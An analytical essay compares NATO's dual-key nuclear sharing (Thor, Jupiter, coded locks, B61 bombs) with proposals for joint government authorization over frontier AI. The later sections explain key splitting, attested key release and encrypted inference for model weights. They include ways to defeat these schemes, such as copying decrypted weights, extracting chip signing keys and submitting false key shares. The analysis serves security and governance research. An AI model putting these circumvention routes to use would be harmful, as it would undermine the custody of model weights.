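# NATO dual-key nuclear sharing as a model for joint authorization over frontier AI

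## How does dual-key control of nuclear weapons work, and did it hold?

Under nuclear sharing, NATO assigns American nuclear weapons to allied forces, which would deliver them in a war. The weapons stay in American custody until then. Dual-key control is a stricter arrangement in which two governments must each act before anyone can use a weapon, so either can block its use. The United States applied it to two types of missile in Europe, the Thor and the Jupiter, between 1959 and 1963. Some writers on AI policy now propose that several governments hold a joint lock on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few of them name NATO's arrangement as their model, but governments built such a lock for the missiles and operated under it for four years.

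The arrangement grew out of a legal problem. In 1956 NATO adopted a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons from the start of a war in Europe, and the allies wanted a part in that defence. But the US Atomic Energy Act barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, NATO's heads of government agreed to a compromise in which the United States would place warheads in Europe near the allied units that might need them, keep them under American guard, and release them to NATO's supreme commander if war came. The fullest official account of what followed is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

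Custody means legal and physical possession of a weapon, not the authority to order its use. An American sergeant could have custody of a warhead that only the president could release. Under the Pentagon's working test, custody held as long as "it would take an act of force" to get at a weapon without authorization.

*Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of control. Positive control is the assurance that a weapon can be used when its holder decides to use it, and negative control is the assurance that nobody can use it without one's consent. The two conflict. For example, a bomb already mounted under an aircraft can be used quickly, but its use is hard to prevent. Eisenhower's military planners expected to fire early and cared mostly about positive control.

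### Launching a Thor

Thor was a liquid-fuelled missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead of 1.44 megatons. In Bermuda in March 1957, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle to deploy it. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans had proposed to man the sites themselves, which caused the British government political trouble at home. Under the eventual deal, the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles and the warheads stayed American.

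The Labour opposition kept pressing ministers about American nuclear operations on British soil. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, found that London asked for a paragraph on any later missiles on American bases that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". A January 1958 draft then set out a dual-key procedure. On 16 February, Macmillan proposed wording that made a launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments", and Eisenhower's advisers recommended accepting it. The governments would decide in the light of the circumstances at the time, having regard to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the mutual defence clause. This wording required a joint decision without committing either government to approve a launch. The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February.

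The first British squadron took over its missiles on 22 June 1959, and deployment was complete by April 1960. The 60 missiles were in groups of three at four main bases and their satellite stations. A US detachment served alongside the RAF crews. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the detachment kept and maintained the warheads, received American release orders, ran the American communications and trained the British.

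An order to fire had to arrive twice. The American order ran from the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bomber and missile force, through the 7th Air Division to the squadron. The British order ran from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. One former launch control officer described the sequence itself to Twigge and Scott in five phases:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
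2. The shelter rolled back, the missile rose to the vertical, and the crew entered the target.
3. The crew loaded the fuel and checked the target data and the valves again.
4. The missile switched to its internal power supply, and the crew topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Authenticated launch codes arrived and the two officers turned their keys. The RAF officer's key initiated the launch. The US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead.

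The launch sequence took 15 minutes. A crew could pause it eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but unfuelled, or two minutes before launch, with the tanks full.

The missile therefore stayed on its pad if the British officer refused, but it might still fly, with an unarmed warhead, if only the American did. Time magazine described newspaper photographs of an American major wearing the keys around his neck, printed beside a picture of the lock they fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

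Under the original plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads away from the missiles, which would have added a further safeguard. Readying Thor would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently.

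From then on, American custody of an armed missile in a British unit depended on one officer with one key. An adviser warned Secretary of State Christian Herter that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys", and that by the same reasoning Britain could claim exclusive custody too. The Pentagon conceded that the two keys gave joint control of the missile system, but held that the American officer's power to stop a launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. James Ramey, executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, disagreed. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, he accepts at most joint custody or joint possession. Ramey's position seems stronger, because the Pentagon's test was easy to pass when taking a key from one officer also counts as an act of force.

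### The Jupiters

The Jupiter was a similar missile. Italy received 30, which were in place from 1960 to 1963, and Turkey received 15. The Turkish sites followed in 1961 and 1962, and the United States removed those missiles in April 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Thor was under joint British and American control, whereas the Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who also commanded American forces there.

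A Jupiter launch in Italy needed physical keys from both Italian and American personnel. This was unusual even in Italy, as Majnemer points out in *A Nuclear Veto*. A consent agreement of January 1962 promised Rome a joint decision on American atomic weapons stockpiled in the country, but only the Jupiters had a second key to enforce it. For everything else, Italy had to trust the Americans to ask. Canada's written right of consent was weaker still. Ottawa won a joint authorization clause in 1963, but notes exchanged in 1965 listed emergencies in which the commander of North American air defence could go ahead without Canadian approval.

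### What the inspectors found

In 1959 an American congressman visiting NATO found that the British officer at a Thor missile held both keys. This meant the United States had no veto over the missile's launch. Betts, who takes the episode from the political scientist Peter Feaver, adds that the Defense Department was indifferent to it.

The hardware also had faults. Twigge and Scott report that in 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault on every missile. The British government later learned that a particular combination of accidents could at one time have launched many American missiles simultaneously. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. These problems seem to have gone by the time of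 the Cuban crisis in October 1962.

These failures weakened American control far more than British control. Twigge and Scott think a British crew could perhaps have armed its own missiles in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered it. They regard an American override of the British veto as virtually inconceivable, because only one American took part in the launch. The host country had the missile, the crew and the base. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his senior officials worried a good deal about unauthorized use of the Jupiters in Turkey.

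Allied aircraft were under weaker control than the missiles because they had no second key. For slower weapons, such as short-range rockets and artillery, the American custodian withheld a part the weapon needed to explode and inserted it only after receiving an authenticated order. Aircraft on quick reaction alert, however, had to be ready within 15 minutes. In January 1960 the supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, ordered NATO's atomic strike forces onto this alert with complete weapons aboard, and the procedure took effect in July.

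Late that year a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, under Representative Chet Holifield, toured the sites. At one airfield the members found German aircraft on routine peacetime alert with nuclear weapons aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. The only American restraint, Betts writes, was one enlisted man for every one or two planes. His instructions for stopping an unauthorized take-off were unclear or impractical. Holifield's report, dated 15 February 1961, described three ways the Americans might lose a weapon: to one deranged member of the host's forces, to a group of officers in a coup, or to the host government during extreme tension.

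In that report, which the Pentagon history quotes at length, Holifield's subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that warheads would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles that carried them, and had then abandoned the practice without telling the committee in time. The subcommittee argued that the executive branch should ask Congress to change the law if it wanted joint possession. Earlier in 1960, before the tour, leading members of the full Joint Committee had disagreed about when custody lapsed. Holifield thought it lapsed when an armed allied aircraft left the ground, while Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought it lapsed as soon as the weapon was loaded.

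The problem lasted partly because few officials outside the military knew the details. A State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961 quotes a typical stockpile agreement, which made custody "the responsibility of the United States" without stating how the Americans would exercise it. Although the department had negotiated these agreements, the Pentagon did not send it the technical arrangements until 30 January 1961, after repeated requests. In the summer of 1960, an official set out to inspect the sites but got no further than Paris because Norstad objected.

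No ally is known to have used this access or tried to. But the inspections showed that in several places the American veto depended on the good faith of the people it was meant to restrain.

### The coded lock

Holifield's subcommittee recommended fitting a permissive action link, or PAL, to every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. A PAL is a lock that prevents the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Early versions used four-digit codes. The latest type uses twelve digits and disables the weapon after repeated wrong attempts.

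The Kennedy administration took office in January 1961 intending to tighten control. Deliveries of further weapons for allied forces stopped while it reviewed the policy. On 1 May 1962, officials told Holifield and his colleagues that the president had decided to resume them, according to the memorandum *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). In June 1962 Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found tactical weapons that still lacked them, and the work took about two more years to finish. The Thors never received PALs, and Britain retired the last of these missiles in August 1963.

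The improvement was large for the Americans. A pilot who took off without permission would now be carrying a bomb that he could not arm, whatever the guard on the tarmac did. Betts says this change made American custody real, when before it had been fictional. A government with competent weapons engineers might still take a stolen bomb apart and rebuild it if it kept the bomb long enough. But a PAL works well against the danger Holifield had described, which was a seizure followed by quick use.

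The PAL also changed the relationship between the two governments, which the phrase "dual key" tends to obscure. Under the Thor system, each government held a key that the other needed. With a PAL, the ally needs a code from the United States, but an American crew needs no code from the ally. The PAL gave Washington reliable negative control but did not change the ally's, which still depended on whether the mission required the ally's own people and equipment.

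### The B61 bombs today

The weapons still under nuclear sharing are B61 gravity bombs, all fitted with PALs. Majnemer cites an estimate of about 100 in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. More recent estimates include another 25 to 30 at Lakenheath in Britain, for delivery by American aircraft. US Air Force units store and guard the bombs in vaults inside aircraft shelters, and the United States keeps control of the arming codes.

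Whether American or allied aircraft would deliver the bombs depends on the base. Belgian, Dutch and German crews would deliver the bombs kept at their own bases. In Italy, Italian aircraft would carry the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi, and American aircraft would carry the 20 to 30 at Aviano. American aircraft would also carry the 20 to 30 at Incirlik in Turkey, although Turkey does not let the United States base the necessary aircraft there permanently.

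According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission requires explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France, and authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. Read literally, this gives some thirty governments a veto. Majnemer doubts that the veto would work. Most allies have no physical means of stopping the United States from using its own bombs. They could withhold aircraft for refuelling or suppressing air defences, but American forces could do that work themselves.

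A host country can order its pilots to stand down, which stops them from delivering the bombs assigned to them. It can also try to close its airspace or obstruct American aircraft and personnel on its territory. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of host countries and of those supplying the delivery vehicles, but this fell short of a formal veto. The United States can decline to release bombs to a reluctant host, and can fly its own aircraft in or the bombs out. To stop that, a host would have to confront American forces on its own soil, and Majnemer considers it unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do so. The host can therefore veto the use of its own crews, but it is doubtful that it can veto the use of the bombs. A British launch officer in 1960 had a stronger veto, because a Thor missile could not be launched without his key.

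### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

There is also a long-running dispute over whether these arrangements are lawful under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, directly or indirectly. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive them.

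The United States interprets the treaty as forbidding transfers but not addressing deployment. In its view, bombs kept on allied territory in American custody have not been transferred, and neither has control over them. The United States might release the bombs if NATO decided to go to war, but under this interpretation the treaty "would no longer be controlling" at that point. The Johnson administration gave this interpretation to the Senate along with the treaty in 1968. American diplomats had already shown it to Soviet negotiators and some other delegations, and defenders of sharing treat the lack of a formal objection as acceptance. By then the United States had dropped the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet with mixed crews and jointly owned missiles, which had been a main Soviet complaint.

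Critics, including many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, answer that the treaty's text contains no exception for war. They argue that a treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would make little sense if it lapsed when the weapons were most likely to spread. In their view, non-nuclear countries already gain a form of indirect control in peacetime by training pilots to drop these bombs and buying aircraft equipped to carry them. They add that a private understanding among some of the negotiators could not bind countries that joined without knowing of it. Russia made similar complaints for years before it announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, a move it then defended by citing NATO's example.

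Much depends on what "control" means, and the treaty does not define it. An American draft of March 1966 had defined it as the right or ability to fire a nuclear weapon without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state. By that standard, a working dual key transfers no control, and a PAL makes that argument stronger. The German alert aircraft of 1960 would have been much harder to defend, since their pilots arguably had the ability to fire, if not the right. The peacetime half of the American case looks fairly strong today because of the locks. They don't help the wartime half, because releasing a bomb to an allied pilot means handing over the bomb and unlocking it.

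## Who has proposed joint control of frontier AI, and what do they take from the nuclear case?

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a readable copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The mostly American companies that trained the leading models keep their weights private, although some other developers publish theirs.

Washington has something like a key to these American models, which gives it negative control over its allies' use of them, but the allies have no such control over American use. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on the AI company Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and banned foreign nationals from using them, which forced an 18-day worldwide shutdown. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, the White House also limited the latest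 model from OpenAI, a rival company, to a small group of approved American firms. The allies were frustrated, but an official expected the summit's closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly.

No AI proposal appears to name NATO nuclear sharing as its model. The proposals instead cite coded locks, the F-35 fighter programme, the physics laboratory CERN or a satellite consortium. This may be because nuclear sharing no longer divides control of the weapon. NATO describes the United States as keeping "absolute control and custody" of its nuclear weapons in Europe. The Thor missile's two-key system would be a closer precedent for several of the proposals.

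The proposals differ widely in what the second party would control. The simplest joint lock is a program that starts only after several people each enter a password. If each person has an off-switch instead, any one of them can stop the program, but nobody needs the others' consent to start it. Other proposals would give an ally a vote, a copy of the model's weights, or a share of the key that decrypts them.

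### A signature before training

Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the closest equivalent to a second launch key. They suggest modifying AI chips to start a large job only after verifying a cryptographic signature from every party. A developer would describe the planned training run, and each party would decide whether to sign. The parties could be governments, or, within one country, regulators and independent auditors. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

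Their precedent is the PAL, the coded lock on American nuclear weapons, which they describe as requiring several authorized people to unlock a weapon. The PAL is a reasonable precedent for a lock that needs more than one person, but a poor one for a lock shared between governments, because in NATO only the ally needs the other side's code. A chip that requires both governments' signatures would work more like the Thor missile's two keys.

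The same proposal appears elsewhere with other precedents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls governments could build into chips, groups several versions together and compares them to the "two-person rule" for nuclear launches. That rule usually applies to two officers of the same government, so it protects against a rogue officer but gives no second government a say. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would need regular permission to keep running, which could require signatures from a set number of a larger group of governors. A single governor would have a veto only if the rule required all of them to sign.

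Haydn Belfield, who worked on the 2024 paper with Sastry, takes up the mechanism in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) and describes it as "akin to distributing a veto". But his plan is aimed mainly at outsiders. The United States and the other countries in the chip supply chain would build the lock into advanced chips so that smuggled chips would be useless. The veto could also protect these countries from one another, but only if each held a signing key and the chips required all the keys.

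Sastry and colleagues say such vetoes make it harder for one reckless developer or government to impose a risk on everyone else. They also warn that a veto gives each holder great power over a technology that many people may want, and that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that the vetoes were supposed to advance. The signers would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, although the details may be commercial or military secrets. A British officer at a Thor site could recognise a launch order, but an ally asked to approve a training run would have to judge what the resulting model might be able to do.

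Sastry and colleagues would extend the signatures beyond training to the riskiest large jobs that run a finished model. But they acknowledge that a trained model can run on much less computing power than it took to train, and that chip controls can't reliably reach small numbers of copies. An ally could therefore have a real veto over training a model but very little control over its use.

### A lock for a rival

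Some proposals would give the second government the lock's design but no control over anyone else's system. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared, or declined to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding used these cases in 2024 to assess whether rivals could cooperate on "Permissive Action Links for AI". He found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties mattered most. Rivals can share a simple safety idea fairly easily, but sharing a complex one takes close technical cooperation, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

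RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same history to China. A country may want its competitor's dangerous systems to be well secured, because an accident or a theft there could harm everyone. The report adds that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation on PALs possible. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer might also make that AI more capable, and suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be less risky subjects for cooperation than technical work.

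This is a sensible use of the PAL precedent, since a PAL mainly helps a government keep control of its own weapons. It has little to do with joint authorization, because the Chinese government would still hold all the codes if the United States gave it a good lock for Chinese models.

### A place in an American project, or a copy of the weights

Belfield's 2025 paper also proposes an AI project run by the United States with its allies and the leading Western companies. His main analogy is the F-35, which several allies helped pay for. Their contributions determined how much technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how early they got the planes. He mentions Britain's purchase of Polaris and Trident missiles in passing, as another case of an ally relying on an American system.

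He considers giving the partners formal power through consensus, one vote per country, or votes weighted by contribution. All of these risk deadlock or the other members outvoting the United States. He therefore expects Washington to make the decisions and the allies to be content with notice and consultation. They could object or leave. The computing clusters would be on American soil, with American agencies in charge of security.

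This gives an ally much less than a second key. It resembles the consultation that NATO promises its members over nuclear use, with withdrawal as the final sanction. Belfield argues that the United States would still have to keep most partners more or less in agreement, and that a project involving several governments could not easily hide a training run or plan a surprise attack. These constraints are real, but an American government in a hurry could ignore them for a while.

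The 2024 paper also describes an arrangement that would give an ally far more, in a passage on a joint AI project that Belfield later built on. After training a model, the project could securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. That company or agency could then offer access to the model at home or adapt it to local uses. Sastry and colleagues call the secure transfer "an extremely challenging problem", because every recipient would have to prevent both theft and misuse.

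Here the ally would possess a copy of the model and could run it during a dispute with Washington. A veto alone would not give it that ability. In nuclear terms, the ally would have positive control, and the United States would lose negative control unless the licensed copy needed continuing American permission to run. Under nuclear sharing, the United States avoids this transfer in peacetime. If several members held licensed copies, none could stop the others from using the model, so possession would not amount to joint authorization.

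Some proposals leave the United States out. Uppsala University (2026) describes a plan for mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", to pool computing power, energy, talent and data in their own frontier project. A small group would begin by sharing costs, access and key decisions. This group would start far behind: the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The group's members could have full control of their own model, but they would have no say over any American one.

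### Shares of a key

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, published through the research organisation Forethought. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the approach as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

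The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% in total. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members.

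With 52% of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The other members would hold only 48% of the votes, so the United States could block any major decision. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the agreement of five other founders. Any four allies could block a major decision together, but no ally could do so alone.

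The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to all nine founders, so that at least six would be needed to decrypt them. In a footnote, MacAskill suggests threshold secret sharing, a standard way of splitting a key so that a set number of pieces can recover it. All the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill intends both measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI.

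The United States could legally veto decryption of the weights, but the encryption would not enforce that veto. Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights together, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. The United States would need at least five other founders to decrypt the weights itself. The table assumes that each founder could use the kill switches alone, which seems the natural reading of the plan.

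| Action | What it requires | Can the US block it alone? | Can one ally block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching an armed Thor | A British and an American key | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary project decision | A majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Major project decision | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Yes | No |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | No |
| Keeping the data centres running | No founder uses a kill switch | Yes | Yes |

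Only the kill switch gives each government the kind of veto that Britain had over Thor. MacAskill doubts this part most. "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this", he writes in a footnote, and he offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. An ally could then make a betrayal less attractive, but it could not stop the other chips from running.

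The draft treaty in the plan's appendix is weaker still. It omits the kill switches, the encryption of the weights, and the requirement that six founders agree to a major decision, and keeps only the two-thirds vote. The eight allied founders hold 15% between them, so they could not block a major decision if the United States found enough votes among the other members.

The United States might not need those votes. Companies could buy the 23% of equity on sale, but they could not vote. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting equity, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or about 67.5%, just over two thirds. The United States could then pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The main plan would still require the support of five other founders, and the lack of that requirement in the draft treaty is the most important difference between the two texts.

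MacAskill presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. He has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead developers to make AI that does what they intend. Unlike most of these proposals, the plan is specific enough to check, and checking it suggests that its protection for allies depends mostly on clauses that the draft treaty leaves out.

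### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Some critics think AI policy should borrow less from nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison is misdirecting policy. One of her objections, which bears directly on joint control, is that a nuclear weapon does its damage when somebody launches it, whereas most of the harm from an AI model would come from people who misuse it after a company releases it to the public, a step with no nuclear equivalent.

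This is a serious problem for the launch key analogy. Two governments can jointly authorize a model's release, but neither can recall the weights once they are published. A model that stays on a company's servers still answers too many requests for any government to approve individually. Yet Gibbons finds the analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Her concern is close to the one behind joint authorization, although the second signatory need not be a foreign government.

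Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, uses the nuclear record more narrowly, arguing that efforts to verify limits on AI can learn from the long history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons. Panda's mostly practical advice is to settle the definitions, avoid planning only for the worst case, and do the technical work before a political opening appears.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear analogy and answers the general criticism by arguing that a comparison can inform policy even where the two cases differ. Hatz also reports a warning from the nuclear record that a club of technologically advanced states can entrench the gap between its members and everyone else. This warning applies to MacAskill's nine founders. MacAskill concedes that the membership he proposes is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option.

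Hatz's answer seems right, at least about the coded lock. Because the PAL works in only one direction, a designer who wants a mutual lock can see that it would have to require a code from the American side as well.

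## Could two governments lock a model so that neither can run it alone?

Two governments can use simple mathematics to lock a stored file of model weights so that neither can open it alone. Keeping joint control after they open it is much harder. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers can then copy the weights.

### Splitting the key

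The governments would first encrypt the weights, making the file useless to anyone without the key, which is a very large number. They would then split the key using threshold secret sharing, which produces n shares such that any k of them recover the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. With two holders, it works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

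Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. A random slope, say 5, gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. One state gets the share f(1) = 12. The other gets f(2) = 17, which is 4 modulo 13. To recover the key, they double the first share and subtract the second, which gives 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, or 7 modulo 13. The same calculation works for any key s and slope a, because 2(s + a) − (s + 2a) = s.

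Either share alone leaves all 13 values of the key possible. The state holding 12 can work out that a key of 0 would mean a slope of 12, a key of 1 would mean a slope of 11, and so on, but it has no reason to favour one pair over another. A real key has up to 78 digits, too many to guess. The states could also create a third share, f(3) = 9, and any two of the three would then recover the key. To require more holders, such as the six of nine in MacAskill's plan, they would replace the line with a more complicated curve.

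Whoever chooses the 7 would know the key without needing any shares. The states can avoid this if each secretly picks a line and they use the sum of the two. For example, 3 + x and 4 + 4x add up to 7 + 5x. Each state tells the other one point on its own line, which is enough to work out the shares of 12 and 4 without either state seeing the 7.

Combining the shares is also risky. If the first state reveals its 12, the second can announce a false share of 5. The first state then computes 19, or 6 modulo 13, which is the wrong key, while the second privately uses its real share to compute the right one. Cryptographic methods can detect a false share, but they cannot make a state hand over its real share once it has seen the other's.

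AI companies may come to use key splitting internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for protecting models against the most capable state hackers. For operations on the most sensitive models and their keys, the draft emphasises dual authorization, in which two authorized people must approve, one of whom must have the highest internal clearance. The company could enforce this rule by splitting a key between them.

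This rule protects a company against a rogue or compromised employee. It gives a foreign government no say, because both people work for the same organization, which can replace either of them or tell both to approve. For the rule to require two states' consent, each state would have to appoint its own approver, whom the other could not instruct or dismiss.

### After the weights are unlocked

An AI chip runs a model by doing arithmetic on the weights, so it needs them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on protecting models in shared data centres, treats full decryption as a practical requirement and warns that insecure backups can defeat the protection. The weights are also unencrypted during training, before there is a finished model to lock, and developers routinely save copies then in case a run crashes.

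A Thor crew would have needed both keys for each missile it fired, but a government that controls the machines needs the other's share of the key only once, because it can then save the decrypted weights and keep using the model. The other government could not easily detect the copy, and no inspection could prove that every copy had been deleted.

A government could also train a similar model from the same data and methods, without using the locked file. A joint project would make this easier because both partners' staff would learn the methods. The SL5 draft covers research and software as well as weights, because an adversary could use that research and software to help build a comparable model. It also covers the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

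Stealing the model is another way to get around the lock. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The task force behind it aims to make defences against such an attacker possible by 2028 or 2029. In a joint project, the thief might be one of the partners, whose staff would start with better access than most outsiders.

### Releasing the key only to approved machines

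The governments could try to keep any person from ever holding the assembled key. Some processors and AI chips can create a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the rest of the computer, including the operating system, cannot read. They can also provide attestation, cryptographic evidence of what hardware and software is in use. A server can require this evidence before it releases a key.

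NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence. The model's owner encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The data centre's operator starts that software in a protected environment. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chips return evidence tied to that number, so nobody can reuse old evidence. If the evidence meets the conditions, a key server sends the key into the protected environment, where the software decrypts the weights.

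A current example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for AI developers whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the specification. The manifest identifies the weights and the approved software, and both the developer and a custodian sign it. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key.

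Two governments could use both features. Each could sign the list of approved software, and either could later refuse to renew. But under the standard, the custodian runs the server that releases the key, so a government acting as custodian might be able to release it alone. A version for two governments would need a server in each country, each holding one share of the key and checking the evidence independently. The protected environment would then do the final calculation, 2 × 12 − 4, so that neither government could see the result.

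The standard is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of the AI chip.

A finished product would still have other limits. OPAQUE acknowledges in its article that approved software with an export function can still export the weights, so both governments would have to examine the code closely. It adds that a software test cannot show that a machine has erased its key. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key.

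That last weakness matters most here, because the most likely attacker is the government with the data centre on its soil. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A host government could spend months trying to break into a chip in a laboratory. An ally would also have to trust the chip makers to protect the keys used for attestation, and NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are all American companies.

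Attested release would still stop an operator who simply tried to run a different program, and it would make a quick seizure much harder. The coded lock on a nuclear bomb offers similar protection. But unlike defeating that lock, which yields only one bomb, extracting the weights once lets a government make as many copies as it likes.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model might seal its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner could not read them directly. This would deal with copies made during training, if the seal held. But their design covers only running a finished model.

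### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, the weights never have to be readable. In secure multi-party computation, each government would hold a random-looking share of every weight, and their computers would exchange messages until they produced an answer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, and the two governments could split the decryption key. Either method could give each government a veto over every use of the model.

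The obstacle is how long these methods take to run. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use them to hide a user's input, a model's weights or both. The largest model anyone had run under full protection of this kind had 13 billion parameters (individual weights), a record set in 2024. Leading models have hundreds of billions or more than a trillion. The review uses published results to project how long larger models would take. The times below are for one token, which is a word or part of a word.

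| Method | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a helper that prepares keys in advance | About 2 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Three parties, each holding shares | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, combining both methods | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | About 4 hours | About 23 hours |

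An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. Even at the fastest rate projected for a protected model, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours, not counting preparation, which involves about 1.4 terabytes of keys per query. Measurements on small models show a similar penalty. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that its encrypted version runs roughly 30,000 times slower than normal.

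Two governments might face higher overheads than these. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Only four defend against a party that cheats, which adds considerably more overhead. Many two-party systems also hide the weights from the customer but not from the company that owns them, the setting that *From Models to Services* (2026) describes. Neither government could be allowed to hold readable weights, and Das and colleagues note that arithmetic on the weights takes more computation when they too are split into shares.

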